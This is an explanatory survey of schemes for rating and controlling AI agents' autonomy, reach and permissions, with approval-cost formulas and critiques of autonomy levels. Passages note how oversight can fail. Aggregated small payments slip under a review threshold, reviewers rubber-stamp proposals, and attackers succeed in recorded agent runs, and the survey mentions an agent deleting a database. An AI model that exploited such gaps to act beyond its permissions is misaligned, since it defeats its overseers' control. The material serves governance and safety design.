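The matrix follows a simple rule. If *i* is the impact, from 1 for constrained to 3 for comprehensive, and *j* is the environment, from 1 for simulated to 3 for physical, then

E = *i* + *j* − 1,

except that an agent that only observes always gets 0. One step up in impact therefore counts exactly as much as one step towards the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer this as a rough guide. They accept that the weights may need adjusting, and that the matrix could also take account of speed, scale and reversibility.

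Adding the two parts loses information. An agent at E.3 could have complete control of a simulation, moderate influence through people, or a small effect on physical objects. The first needs a secure sandbox, the second needs people who check its advice, and the third may need a physical guard. Someone choosing controls would do better to record the row and column than the sum.

### Four systems compared

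Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four systems to show how the dimensions combine. The systems include AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and Waymo's self-driving taxis.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
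| Waymo vehicle | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at autonomy level A.3. AlphaGo chooses its moves alone, but people start and end its games, and the worst it can do is lose. Claude can carry out long sequences of actions unsupervised, including operating a web browser and sending instructions directly to other software. A company using Claude has to restrict the passwords it can use and log what it does, which would be pointless for AlphaGo. The autonomy scale is therefore not sufficient, because the two agents differ in efficacy and need different control measures despite having the same autonomy level.

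That separation depends on a judgement about AlphaGo, though. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate it E.1 because it cannot change the rules and affects only the result of a game. But they also write that it shows complete mastery within its small domain. Another rater might call this comprehensive control of a simulated environment, which would put AlphaGo at E.3 alongside Claude. The E.1 rating is reasonable, but two careful people could rate the same system two levels apart.

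A profile describes a deployment, so it can change while the model stays the same. Giving a chatbot access to payment software raises its efficacy, and giving it a memory lets it pursue goals over a longer time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore suggest reassessing agents regularly in each setting where people use them.

### Which autonomy levels change oversight

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want the strength of oversight to match an agent's independence, but their 2025 paper gives specific measures for only part of the scale. At A.1, periodic review may be enough, while at A.4 people may need to monitor the agent continuously and be able to override it. An A.5 agent is undesirable unless it is robustly aligned with what people want, its efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are significantly limited. The boundary between A.4 and A.5 therefore matters for decisions, because crossing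 it calls for containment.

In the middle of the scale, moving up a level changes oversight only because the levels describe what the principal does. If the refund agent moves from A.1 to A.2, a clerk has to stay engaged and be ready to take over. If it moves to A.3, the clerk can do other work until the agent needs input on a critical decision, so somebody has to decide which refunds are critical. Neither move changes containment, and the paper does not specify whether an A.3 agent needs periodic review, continuous monitoring or something in between.

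The measures also seem to come in a strange order, because someone following both the definitions and the recommendations might watch an agent closely at A.2, relax at A.3 and watch it closely again at A.4. The principal of an A.2 agent must already be ready to take over at any time, which sounds much like the monitoring and override recommended at A.4. The best explanation is that the two levels involve different kinds of supervision. At A.2 a person takes part in the task, while at A.4 a separate monitoring system checks an agent that does the task alone. The same distinction explains how Kasirzadeh and Gabriel can write both that more autonomy requires less oversight and that more autonomous agents need more of it.

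The *Nature* version keeps the four dimensions and the same example systems. In its abstract, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe agentic profiles as guidance for AI governance, whereas in the earlier abstract they wrote of an opportunity to develop approaches to it. 凤凰网 reports more practical changes: highly autonomous systems need full logs of their actions, built-in stopping conditions and a kill switch, and the people supervising them need enough time, information and authority to step in. An agent running a power grid could misread a change in voltage and reroute power wrongly several times before anybody understood the first alarm.

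These measures make A.4 more definite, but they still concern the top of the scale. Efficacy is also supposed to affect how strong the chain of accountability should be, but the article leaves questions of liability, such as how a profile relates to tort law or a duty to supervise, to later research.

### Agents that act on live software

Many current agents fit none of the three environments. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions. The first works in a mediated environment, because a person decides whether to trade. The second is not in a simulation, does not act through a person and does not handle physical objects. The same is true of a refund agent that sends bank transfers and a coding agent that deletes a company's database.

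They place Claude 3.5 Sonnet mainly in a mediated environment but note that it can act more directly through other software. If all software counts as mediated, a refund agent with constrained impact is at E.2, the same level as ChatGPT-3.5, which could not pay anyone. If every environment without a human intermediary counts as physical, the refund agent is at E.3.

The second reading is better for choosing controls because it depends on whether a person can stop an action before it takes effect. A separate row for live software would be clearer but hard to place, because deleting the only copy of a database may do far more lasting damage than a warehouse robot putting a box on the wrong shelf.

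The definition of a mediated environment also mixes reach with human involvement. If the retailer requires a clerk to make every payment the agent recommends, the agent has less autonomy, but it also moves into a mediated environment, which can lower its efficacy. The two scores are therefore not fully independent, and a regulator who adds them together may count the clerk's involvement twice.

The matrix also has no place for reversibility, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention it as one way environments differ. Two refund agents that act without approval could have identical profiles even if one issues store credit and the other sends bank transfers. Only the agent sending bank transfers needs a spending cap, because its refunds are harder to reverse. Even the full profile is therefore not enough to determine which controls an agent needs.

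### Autonomy and agency in regulated work

Safin and Balta use only two scales and build reversibility into one of them. Their autonomy levels follow the user roles of Feng and colleagues, and their "agency" levels describe what an agent can perceive and affect.

| Agency level | What the agent can do | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model only | Work with the text it receives | Draft a reply to a complaint |
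| 2. Internal | Use safe local tools | Check a form for missing details |
| 3. Read-only | Read external sources | Look up the order |
| 4. Reversible | Make changes that are cheap to undo | Prepare a refund for a clerk to release |
| 5. Commit | Make changes that are costly to undo | Send a bank transfer |

This handles live software better than the efficacy matrix does, because the level no longer depends on whether an agent's actions are physical. An agent that issues store credit would be at level 4 if the retailer can easily cancel the credit, while one that sends bank transfers would be at level 5.

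Safin and Balta then describe six tactics that change an agent's position on the two scales. Three of them affect autonomy:

- A *checkpoint* makes the agent pause at a fixed step, however confident it is.
- *Escalation* makes it pause when it judges that it cannot continue reliably.
- *Delegation* gives part of the work to another agent instead of a person, which raises autonomy.

The other three affect agency:

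- *Tool provisioning* adds or removes tools.
- *Tool fencing* limits what a tool will accept. A payment tool could reject any refund above €100, even if the model ignored its instructions.
- *Write staging* stores a change as a draft until someone confirms it, which turns a level 5 action into a level 4 one.

Designers choose a suitable combination of autonomy and agency and then use the tactics to achieve it, since the scores do not automatically produce a list of controls. An agent that only reads and summarises new laws could run unattended, but one that changes official records should act only when a person tells it to, unless the designers can justify more autonomy. Safin and Balta draw curves through combinations they consider equally workable, but the curves are sketches without measurements, so they do not show how much supervision a given amount of reach requires.

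The reversible and commit levels are also harder to separate than they appear in the table. Safin and Balta rate the emails their document-sorting agent sends as reversible, and regard the recipients as a natural check on errors. But a recipient may read a misdirected email before forwarding it, and if it contains someone's medical details, the harm may already be done.

Another difficulty is that, on this definition, a new tool raises an agent's agency only if it helps the agent do more of its assigned work. Suppose the retailer gives its refund agent a tool for editing the staff payroll, which is useless for refunds. The agency level stays the same, but a fraudster who takes control of the agent could use the tool to change salaries. Safin and Balta's advice to remove tools that a task does not need addresses this danger, but their scale does not reflect it.

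### Twelve scores and three tiers

The TrustX framework of Liu and colleagues splits reach much more finely. Its rubric scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions. These include how many systems the agent can reach, how many people an error would affect, whether anyone can undo its actions, how sensitive its data is and how that data could leak. Others cover memory, control over other agents and whether mistakes can build up over time.

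If the scores are *s*₁ to *s*₁₂, the rule for choosing a tier is

T = max(*s*₁, …, *s*₁₂),

except that an agent at autonomy level 5 always goes into tier 3. Liu and colleagues also calculate an average, which they say helps to distinguish low from medium risk, but it cannot affect the result, because any score above 1 already takes the agent out of the low tier. A separate classification of how agentic the system is, based on six properties such as having a goal and being able to adapt, does not affect the tier either.

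Taking the highest score ensures that one dangerous feature, such as the decision support system's access to regulated data, isn't masked by many harmless ones. That system's average score is only 1.42, yet it is in a higher tier than the more autonomous transaction agent. A scheme based on autonomy alone would reverse their order.

The drawback is that most agents end up near the top. Of the 3¹² = 531,441 possible sets of scores, one leads to the low tier, 4,095 lead to the middle tier, and the other 527,345, or 99%, lead to the high tier. Real agents are not spread evenly over these combinations, but the seven examples that Liu and colleagues give show a similar pattern, with four in the high tier, three in the middle and none in the low. Even a tool that only suggests code to a programmer is in the middle tier, although elsewhere in the paper Liu and colleagues expect such tools to be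 in the lowest.

Liu and colleagues consider the objection that this is too restrictive. They acknowledge that Britain's National Health Service introduced ambient voice technology despite its high-risk features, and that it made clinical work much more efficient. They answer that finding serious risks early helps developers build safeguards and so supports innovation in the long run. Finding risks early may help developers build safeguards, but that doesn't show that every agent with one high score needs the same ones.

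A system that reads patient records and a robot that could injure someone both get third-party validation and continuous monitoring. But the records system mainly needs limits on where the records can go, while the robot needs a way to stop it moving. This information is in the twelve scores but not in the tier. A separate checklist partly makes up for this, because ticking an item such as "financial transaction processing" can change which controls the framework recommends without changing the tier. Organisations that use the framework would benefit from keeping the individual scores and choosing controls from them.

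### Too many combinations to regulate

Four scales with six levels each allow 6⁴ = 1,296 profiles. No regulator could write a separate set of rules for each, and few companies could follow them. A single scale from 1 to 5 is much easier to explain to a purchasing manager or put in a contract.

However, rules can be written for single boundaries instead of whole profiles. If each boundary adds its own measures regardless of the other scores, the four scales need at most 4 × 5 = 20 rules. Most of those boundaries need no rule, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel name measures at only a few points on each scale. With one important threshold per scale, four rules give 2⁴ = 16 possible outcomes.

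The AI Agent Index already uses cut-offs of this kind to decide which products to catalogue. It includes only products that operate with minimal human oversight, plan towards complex goals with at least three tool calls of their own, can change things in their environment and handle a variety of related tasks. These cut-offs are designed for a catalogue and may be wrong for safety, but they show that people can use four dimensions without considering 1,296 cases.

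For control, the most useful thresholds need not come from the same four dimensions. Here is one possible set, based on measures from the schemes above:

| Question about the agent | Measure if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does it act without approval for each consequential step? | Continuous monitoring and a way to override it |
| Can it change live systems directly? | Limits built into its tools |
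| Are any of its actions costly to undo? | Approval or a draft stage for those actions |
| Does it use regulated data? | Limits on where the data can go |

The refund agent that sends bank transfers by itself would need the first three measures, and perhaps the fourth if complaints include health information. AlphaGo would need at most the first, and even that would be excessive because nothing it does matters outside the game. The first rule should therefore apply only to agents that can affect something important, so it depends on two dimensions.

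Such interactions limit how far anyone can simplify the rules. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also combine dimensions when they permit full autonomy (A.5) only if efficacy is contained. But autonomy and efficacy have just 36 combinations, few enough to print on one page, and a yes-or-no threshold on each reduces them to four.

The thresholds still omit how much is at stake. All four questions have the same answers for an agent that can send €20 as for one that can send €4,000. Both agents need a limit built into the payment tool, but the retailer has to set the amount based on its refund records and how much it can afford to lose.

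## The view that levels belong to permissions and actions

The online retailer could treat a €20 store credit and a €4,000 bank transfer differently if it set an autonomy level for each kind of action instead of one for the whole refund agent. ExxonMobil's framework still gives each system a single level, but that level records what the company permits, separately from what the system can do. Newer schemes in medicine, security and finance let one agent have several levels at once.

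### Capability as a ceiling

Zheng and colleagues designed the framework to fit a review process that ExxonMobil had already run for two years, with risk questionnaires, trained advisers and a dashboard for tracking AI projects. They say the process worked well for earlier kinds of AI but lacked a clear definition of an agent and a structured way to decide how much autonomy to allow one.

The framework has five capability levels, C1 to C5, and five levels of allowed autonomy, A1 to A5. Each capability level sets the highest permission a system can have.

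| Capability | What the system can do | Highest permission | What that permission allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Recognise patterns and return results when called | A1 | Small tasks on a person's command |
| C2 | Reason well enough to help with decisions | A2 | Advice only |
| C3 | Plan, call tools and complete a defined task | A3 | Multi-step work under supervision |
| C4 | Plan open-ended work from a goal | A4 | Open-ended work within fixed constraints, including irreversible actions |
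| C5 | Run, monitor and adapt a whole operation | A5 | Decisions within a policy, without human intervention |

Reviewers assess the system's capability first. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable, taking into account the possible impact, whether people can reverse the system's actions, and who answers for failures. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower permission. For a system with capability *c*, the highest level they can grant is in effect

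A = the highest *k* ≤ *c* at which the risk is acceptable.

If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system. The company can also choose a lower level than the formula allows. A better model raises the highest level the formula allows, but the system gets no more authority until reviewers approve it.

The proposal depends mostly on how "acceptable" is judged. Zheng and colleagues rely on ExxonMobil's existing questionnaires for that judgement and suggest that other organisations use their own.

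### Two systems below their ceilings

The first of ExxonMobil's two examples is a system that repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. When someone asks it to find and fix gaps, a supervisor agent divides the work among four specialist agents. Each specialist is only at C3, but together they can find a gap, diagnose its cause and start a job to fill it, so the whole system is at C4.

ExxonMobil runs the data-repair system at A3, with a person who monitors the results and approves consequential actions. An unsupervised repair job could corrupt data that other systems depend on, introduce unnoticed errors or waste computing power. The company still let the system act because people can check its output against known correct data, each of its specialists reasons in only three or four steps, and repairs are reversible. Zheng and colleagues consider A2 workable too. Their case for A3 depends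 on the checks, because people have to notice an error before they can reverse it.

The second system advises engineers who run oil and gas wells and have to review about 20,000 field reports a year. It searches the reports, reads engineering drawings and calculates what size of equipment a well needs. It is at C3, but ExxonMobil allows it only A2, so engineers make every consequential decision. Engineers have no independent record to check its conclusions against, and interpreting them often takes experience that nobody has written down. If engineers install the wrong equipment in a well, they cannot undo the mistake.

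Zheng and colleagues argue that a failure at A2 is a flawed recommendation that an engineer can catch. However, one reason for choosing A2 is that the conclusions are difficult to check, which also makes flawed recommendations harder to catch. ExxonMobil partly addresses this by having conventional software verify some of the system's reasoning.

Both decisions are sensible, and neither follows from capability alone. But Zheng and colleagues give no error rates or accident records for either system, so the examples show how the method works but not that it prevents harm.

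### Do the permission levels rise with risk?

The lowest boundary is odd because an agent can move up a level by losing access. An A1 agent executes small tasks on command, while an A2 agent only advises. A refund agent that sends €40 when a clerk presses a button is A1. If the retailer takes away its access to the payment system, so that it can only recommend refunds, it moves up to A2.

Other schemes treat giving advice as the lowest level of autonomy. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computing jobs. The system has three levels: "assist", where the agent only answers and proposes; "approve", where a person must consent to higher-risk actions; and "autopilot". Its developers have not moved any kind of action to autopilot.

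Zheng and colleagues chose their order because the person who gave a command can correct a mistake in a small task, whereas bad advice can distort much larger decisions. The oil-field adviser, for example, could do more damage with a recommendation than the refund agent could with one €40 payment. But they are comparing advice on big decisions with action on small ones. For decisions of the same size, an agent that only advises is usually safer.

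The order also causes a problem for the procedure. If reviewers decided that the oil-field adviser was too risky at A2, they would next consider A1, which by definition lets it execute tasks. They would presumably want a narrow tool that only returns a calculation, but the definition of A1 doesn't require that. Moving from A1 to A2 does change the control measures, from limits on what a command can do to checks on the advice, but it doesn't reliably increase risk.

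The boundary between A2 and A3 is much clearer, because at A3 the agent starts to act on its own plans. Each action then needs a person's approval, a way to reverse it or some other safeguard. Because any one of these is enough, two agents at A3 can need different kinds of oversight. A refund agent that needs a clerk's approval for every bank transfer is at A3, and so is one that issues cancellable store credit by itself. The first needs a clerk on duty, while the second needs someone to review and cancel credits afterwards.

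Moving from A3 to A4 removes approval of individual actions, even irreversible ones, so the company has to set limits in advance, such as a spending cap.

The difference between A4 and A5 is less clear. At A4, people set goals and constraints and remain available for exceptions, while at A5 they set a policy and the agent makes decisions under it without them. The refund agent might settle complaints at A4 and pass unusual ones to a clerk, but at A5 it might run the whole complaints department. Both versions act without waiting for approval and depend on limits that people wrote beforehand. The only clear change in oversight is that nobody has to be on call at A5, which is part of the definition. Zheng and colleagues ask for stronger justification and safeguards at both levels but don't name a containment measure that only A5 needs. Their two deployments are at A2 and A3, so they don't test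 this boundary either.

A single permission also covers actions with very different risks. The data-repair system reads logs, diagnoses faults and starts repair jobs, but only the repair jobs can corrupt anything. Zheng and colleagues suggest that some of the oil-field adviser's reversible subtasks could advance to A3 separately, which is a step towards a finer division.

### Clinical levels for a task and an action

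*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 24 November 2026) bases its scheme on that division. Each level applies to a task-action pair in a particular workflow, such as renewing a prescription for a stable patient, so one clinical system can have several levels.

The examples below show how a system that helps to manage blood pressure might fit the scale.

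| Level | Name | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Lists the patient's recent readings |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Suggests a higher dose |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares a prescription for a doctor to sign |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Renews an unchanged prescription under set conditions |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Adjusts the dose over several months |

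A system moves from A1 to A2 when it starts to prepare executable orders. If it only suggests a dose, a doctor still has to write the prescription, but a prescription it has prepared can be sent with one careless click. Liu and Liu therefore require explicit, informed authorisation in each individual case before the order is released.

When a system moves from A2 to A3, it starts to execute orders without that authorisation, so the hospital has to control the action in advance. Liu and Liu propose two documents for this. An "automation scope of practice" records what the system may do and under which conditions, much as a nurse's scope of practice does. An "autonomy safety case" links that authority to evidence from the actual deployment and states the remaining risks. If the conditions no longer hold, the hospital withholds, downgrades or suspends the action.

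Both boundaries matter for decisions. The first adds an approval by definition, but the second also changes what the hospital must document and prove. The levels are less informative about containment. Renewing a skin cream and renewing a strong painkiller could both be at A3, so the scope of practice has to record the difference. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* uses the same idea and sorts tasks by clinical risk, how easily someone can verify the output, time pressure and how much the task depends on a doctor's judgement.

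*Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes a draft Utah law with a similar dividing line. An "assistive" system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A "directive" system acts before a provider reviews the action, but only under an approved written protocol. A third class covers systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. The draft, which the state posted for comment on 24 November, has no bill number yet.

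*Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026), by the same two researchers, combines this approach with a ceiling like ExxonMobil's for machines that touch patients. It requires a machine to be competent, but also makes its authority over an action depend on whether staff could detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse or compensate for it, and keep the harm within limits. A robot that repositions patients might be competent and still not get permission, because nobody could stop it in time.

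These are proposals. Liu and Liu say independent researchers still need to test whether different people would assign the same levels and whether the scheme improves care.

### Actions sorted by what a mistake would cost

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) applies the idea to agents that do security work. Its main example is an agent that removes phishing messages from employees' mailboxes. The agent can read every mailbox without changing anything, but one wrong deletion may permanently destroy a legitimate message. In his summary for SANS, a security training organisation, Zeltser divides actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, and gives each its own autonomy level. The phishing agent could read messages on its own but still need approval to delete them.

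A company can also change the action instead of the level. If the agent moves messages to a quarantine from which an administrator can restore them, it can handle routine removals without approval.

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) sort actions into twelve classes, from reading data to creating other agents. They argue that, judged by type of action alone, a fully autonomous agent that only reads is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for someone to approve with one click. A scale based on the user's role would reverse the order. Hsu and colleagues record the sensitivity of the data separately, since reading medical files or trade secrets can be risky too.

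All these schemes depend on knowing which actions people can undo, and Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, show how demanding that is. They say that an agent or its user can restore the earlier state exactly only under three conditions:

- somebody has a full record of the earlier state
- the agent or its user can write that state back without anyone else's help
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change

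Store credit fails the third condition as soon as the customer reads the email announcing it. The retailer can still cancel the credit, but this only compensates for issuing it and doesn't restore the earlier situation, because the retailer may then have to deal with an angry customer.

Classes of action don't account for how much money is involved, so the retailer has to decide which payments a clerk should check by comparing the likely loss with the cost of checking.

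### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose *p* is the probability that an action is wrong, *H* is the harm if it is, *d* is the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and *c* is the cost of one review. A review is worth its cost when

*p* × *H* × *d* > *c*.

The left side is the expected loss that a review prevents. In this illustrative example, one agent handles both refunds and supplier payments, 1% of its actions are wrong, a clerk catches 60% of the errors, and each review costs €5. If an error gets through, the whole amount is lost.

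| Action | Expected loss prevented | Cost of review | Review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50,000 transfer to a supplier | €300 | €5 | Yes |
| €4,000 refund for a sofa | €24 | €5 | Yes |
| €40 refund for a kettle | €0.24 | €5 | No |

The break-even amount is *c* / (*p* × *d*), or about €833. A single approval rule for the whole agent would be wasteful or dangerous. Reviewing 10,000 kettle refunds would cost €50,000 and prevent about €2,400 in losses, while dropping all reviews would leave the supplier payments unchecked.

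The same formula shows why reversibility matters. If the retailer refunds the sofa in store credit and can recover 90% of any mistaken credit, the harm falls from €4,000 to €400. A review then prevents only €2.40 in expected losses and no longer pays for itself.

The result also depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If the clerk catches only 10% of them, the break-even amount rises to €5,000, and reviewing the €4,000 bank transfer isn't worth €5 either. The transfer still wouldn't be safe, so the retailer would need a better check, or a limit that works without the clerk.

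In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives the same kind of rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Misreading one letter in a description may cost nothing, while reading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 could cause a large overpayment, so no single threshold suits every error. The result is theoretical and depends on the reviewers' skill and on whether errors tend to occur together.

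*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists five properties that should limit how far anyone automates an action, including two more that the formula leaves out. One is time. If an action has to happen faster than a competent person could review it, the company must either let it go ahead without approval or not automate it. The other is exposure to attackers. The 1% error rate assumes that mistakes are accidental, but a fraudster would try to cause errors in the payments where they cost most.

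### Hundreds of permissions to audit

A company that gives each agent one level can list its agents on a page. Permissions for each action are harder to keep track of, and an auditor may struggle to tell whether they are right. Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 536 tools that an agent could call, from 20 software servers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a trade-off: classes of actions that are too broad block safe actions, while classes that are too narrow become a burden to maintain.

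People may also disagree about the classes. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the catalogue's ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 75 of the new labels matched the originals and 67 were stricter. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports a test in which three AI models, simulating reviewers, judged 125 actions by a coding agent. The "cautious" reviewer labelled 45 actions safe and the "pragmatic" one 87. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these did.

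One reply is that most permissions need little attention. Waghmare and Sufi put 333 of their 536 tools, or 62%, in the class for actions such as reading, which leave nothing to undo. Unclassified tools get the strictest class by default, so failing to classify one leads to an unnecessary approval request rather than an unsupervised deletion.

Companies can also group permissions. *PegasusAI Studio* lets agents edit files in the user's project folders freely but requires them to ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder, where a change could alter the agent's own permissions. Zeltser uses one row for each workflow where mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. Each row lists the person who answers for the agent, the point at which someone can approve or roll back an action, the remaining risk, and the date when the permission expires. An auditor can check much of this without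 studying every tool.

This makes the burden manageable, but ExxonMobil has a fair argument for its simpler scale. Lawyers and risk managers have to use the framework as well as engineers, and they may ignore one they find too complicated. A company could give each agent on its list a single level and use separate permissions for actions that can do serious damage.

### Harmless steps that add up

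An agent can also cause harm through a series of actions that are each acceptable. With a review threshold of €833, it could send a fraudster €50,000 in 1,250 payments of €40 without any review. A daily limit of €2,000 on total payments would stop it after 50 payments in a day.

Actions that are acceptable individually can also combine to create risks that don't involve money. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular tests, and is travelling when a test is due. An agent reschedules the test, continues the approved dose, tells the patient that the last result was fine and closes the task. Each step is defensible, but if the closed task held the only reminder, nobody may notice that the patient never had the test.

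Liu and Liu propose a ledger of obligations, kept outside the agent's control. The test would stay on the ledger, with a deadline and a responsible person, until someone had reviewed the result. They would also count the consequential actions the agent had taken since a clinician last reassessed the case, and suspend some of its permissions when too little time remained to correct a mistake. Nobody has yet tested the scheme on patients.

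Waghmare and Sufi tested a simpler rule based on the whole session. Reading a file is harmless, and so is sending most messages, but an agent that does both can leak the file. Once an agent has read any data, the rule requires approval for every action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. The researchers applied the rule to recordings of earlier agent runs. In 29 of these, an attacker had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The rule would have stopped all 29 actions for approval, compared with 18 for a rule based only on whether each action read or wrote something. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, it raised the number of approval requests from 1,895 to 1,904.

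That is a large gain for little extra work, but all 11 additional cases came from treating web page visits as a possible way to leak data. The runs also used only one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody knows whether a person would have refused the requests.

Errors can also spread from one unreviewed action to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this with *a*, the share of actions that nobody reviews, *h*, the expected harm from one of them, and β, which measures how strongly errors spread. The average cost per action is

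(1 − *a*)*c* + *ah*(1 + β*a*).

The first term is the cost of reviews and the second is the harm from unreviewed actions. If β is zero, the company should review everything when *h* is greater than *c* and nothing when it is smaller. If β is positive and *h* is smaller than *c*, the company minimizes the sum of the two terms by leaving a share (*c* − *h*) / (2β*h*) of actions unreviewed, or all actions if that exceeds 1.

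For the kettle refunds, *h* is €0.40 (1% of €40) and *c* is €5, so some review becomes worthwhile only if β is above 5.75. At that value, each refund would be almost seven times as harmful if none were reviewed as it would be if errors did not spread. Errors are unlikely to spread that much among separate refunds, but it is quite possible in a data-repair system whose later jobs rely on earlier ones. The model leaves out errors that reviewers miss, so it somewhat overstates the value of checking.

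Several agents together may perform an action that none of them could perform alone. Hsu and colleagues give the example of one agent that retrieves data, another that prepares a transaction and a third that submits it. They would test and describe the three as one system, much as ExxonMobil rates the capability of its data-repair system as a whole.

### Companies that choose their own levels

Under most of these schemes, the organisation that wants to use an agent also decides how much autonomy the agent gets. Two companies could run the same data-repair system, one at A2 and the other at A4, and each could call its risk acceptable.

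The review formula shows how their incentives can go wrong. Suppose a payment company moves €50,000 of a customer's money, but its contract limits what it owes for a mistake to €500. A review still prevents €300 in expected losses, but the company would bear only €3 of them. Since the review costs €5, the company saves money by skipping it.

Hsu and colleagues propose three levels of evidence for a company's description of its agent. For an *asserted* profile, the company compiles the description from its own documents and settings. For a *validated* profile, it also tests the agent. For a *verified* profile, an independent assessor runs the tests.

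The evidence can override the label. If a company says that a person approves every material action, the logs should show reviewers taking time over their decisions and sometimes changing or rejecting a proposal. If the reviewers approve every proposal without considering it, the agent moves up a tier regardless of its settings. Assessors can also plant harmless but incorrect proposals and count how many the reviewers catch, which would give the retailer a measured value for *d* instead of a guess.

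Independent tests can expose a false description, but they do not stop a company from choosing too much autonomy and describing it accurately. Hsu and colleagues leave the choice of controls to the institution and its regulators. To stop the payment company from skipping the review, a regulator would have to require one for large transfers, or a court would have to make the company pay more than €500 of the loss.

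## The view that autonomy levels should be abandoned

Approval steps protect a company only to the extent that reviewers catch errors. Some researchers think that autonomy levels distract from this problem and that engineers should stop using them. The dispute began in military robotics, before today's AI agents existed. Recent critics of how people supervise AI agents mostly don't call for dropping levels, but their evidence about human reviewers strengthens the older argument.

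### The Defense Science Board's advice

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, urged the Department of Defense to "abandon the debate over definitions of levels of autonomy". It thought the armed forces used too little autonomy, partly because the word made some commanders imagine computers taking uncontrolled action.

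One objection was that a vehicle does not have a single level. A drone might follow its route without help while a person decides where to point its camera, so it would be at a high level for one function and a low level for another. The division of work can also change between take-off, the main part of the mission and landing.

The task force also thought that planners had misread Sheridan. His scale gave engineers words for what a person and a machine were doing at a given moment, but planners had turned it into a development plan in which each level was a milestone. Programmes then focused on the computer's functions instead of what the crew and the computer could achieve together. The task force said this produced brittle designs that needed extra staff whenever something unexpected happened.

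It proposed that designers examine how each system divides work among the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander, how that division changes during a mission, and what the design gives up. For example, a plan that is optimal for expected conditions may fail badly when conditions change.

This advice concerns design and procurement, and the task force did not consider whether a level could trigger a safety rule. The task force's first objection is a good reason not to give a whole agent one label, but schemes that set a level for each action already avoid that problem. The proposed replacement would also be hard to write into law because it consists of questions for designers and has no thresholds.

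### New work for people

*The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) endorsed the advice and added other objections, including that levels do not always have a clear order. A machine may be free to act alone without being competent to do so, which the paper calls over-trust. The opposite error, under-reliance, is to restrict a machine that could do more by itself. NASA did this with its early Mars rovers, which a large team of engineers directed closely because a failure would have been so expensive. A single number cannot distinguish these errors, but ExxonMobil's separate ratings for capability and permission can.

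Their more serious objection is that automation changes people's work rather than just removing it. Someone with a household robot no longer does the chore, but has to set the robot's goals, watch its progress and correct it. Machines can also create new mental work at inconvenient times and leave people without the background they need to make a decision. Bradshaw and colleagues cite the "law of stretched systems", which holds that organisations use any gain in efficiency to demand more work at a faster pace. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) likewise rejects the belief that automation reduces the need for staff and training.

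Suppose a clerk at the online retailer can settle 20 refunds an hour by hand. Once the refund agent prepares the refunds, a manager may expect the clerk to approve 400 an hour, which leaves nine seconds for each. Sheridan's scale would put the agent at step 5 whether the clerk approves 20 an hour or 400.

In their 2013 article, Bradshaw and colleagues expected machines to remain limited in generality for the foreseeable future, but agents now browse the web, write code and edit documents. Their point about new human work does not depend on that forecast, though, because a more general agent can give its supervisor more kinds of work to check.

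### Control before harm and oversight after it

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" for operational measures that people take before or while a system runs, usually to prevent failures. "Oversight" covers reviews after the event and the work of managers and regulators. In their terms, the retailer's spending cap and the clerk's approval are control, while a monthly audit of refunds is oversight.

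Control requires either limits set in advance or a person who can judge the situation in time. Manheim and Homewood argue that many AI systems allow neither. Engineers can set a safe dose range for a medical infusion pump, but they cannot list every situation a general-purpose agent may meet. People also cannot step in if the system acts too quickly or its effects are too hard to foresee. When an AI model changes a complex program, for example, a person watching may achieve little, because even the program's developers often do not know what the change will affect.

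Manheim and Homewood criticize levels using a model of decision-making by the military strategist John Boyd, which has four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. Orienting means making sense of what one has observed. They argue that levels highlight who decides and who acts, while the failures that critics associate with levels happen mainly at the orientation stage, when people lose track of the situation, miss a change in context or trust the system too much. These criticisms come from a review by Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), who conclude that control works better as collaboration between people and AI than as human supervision alone.

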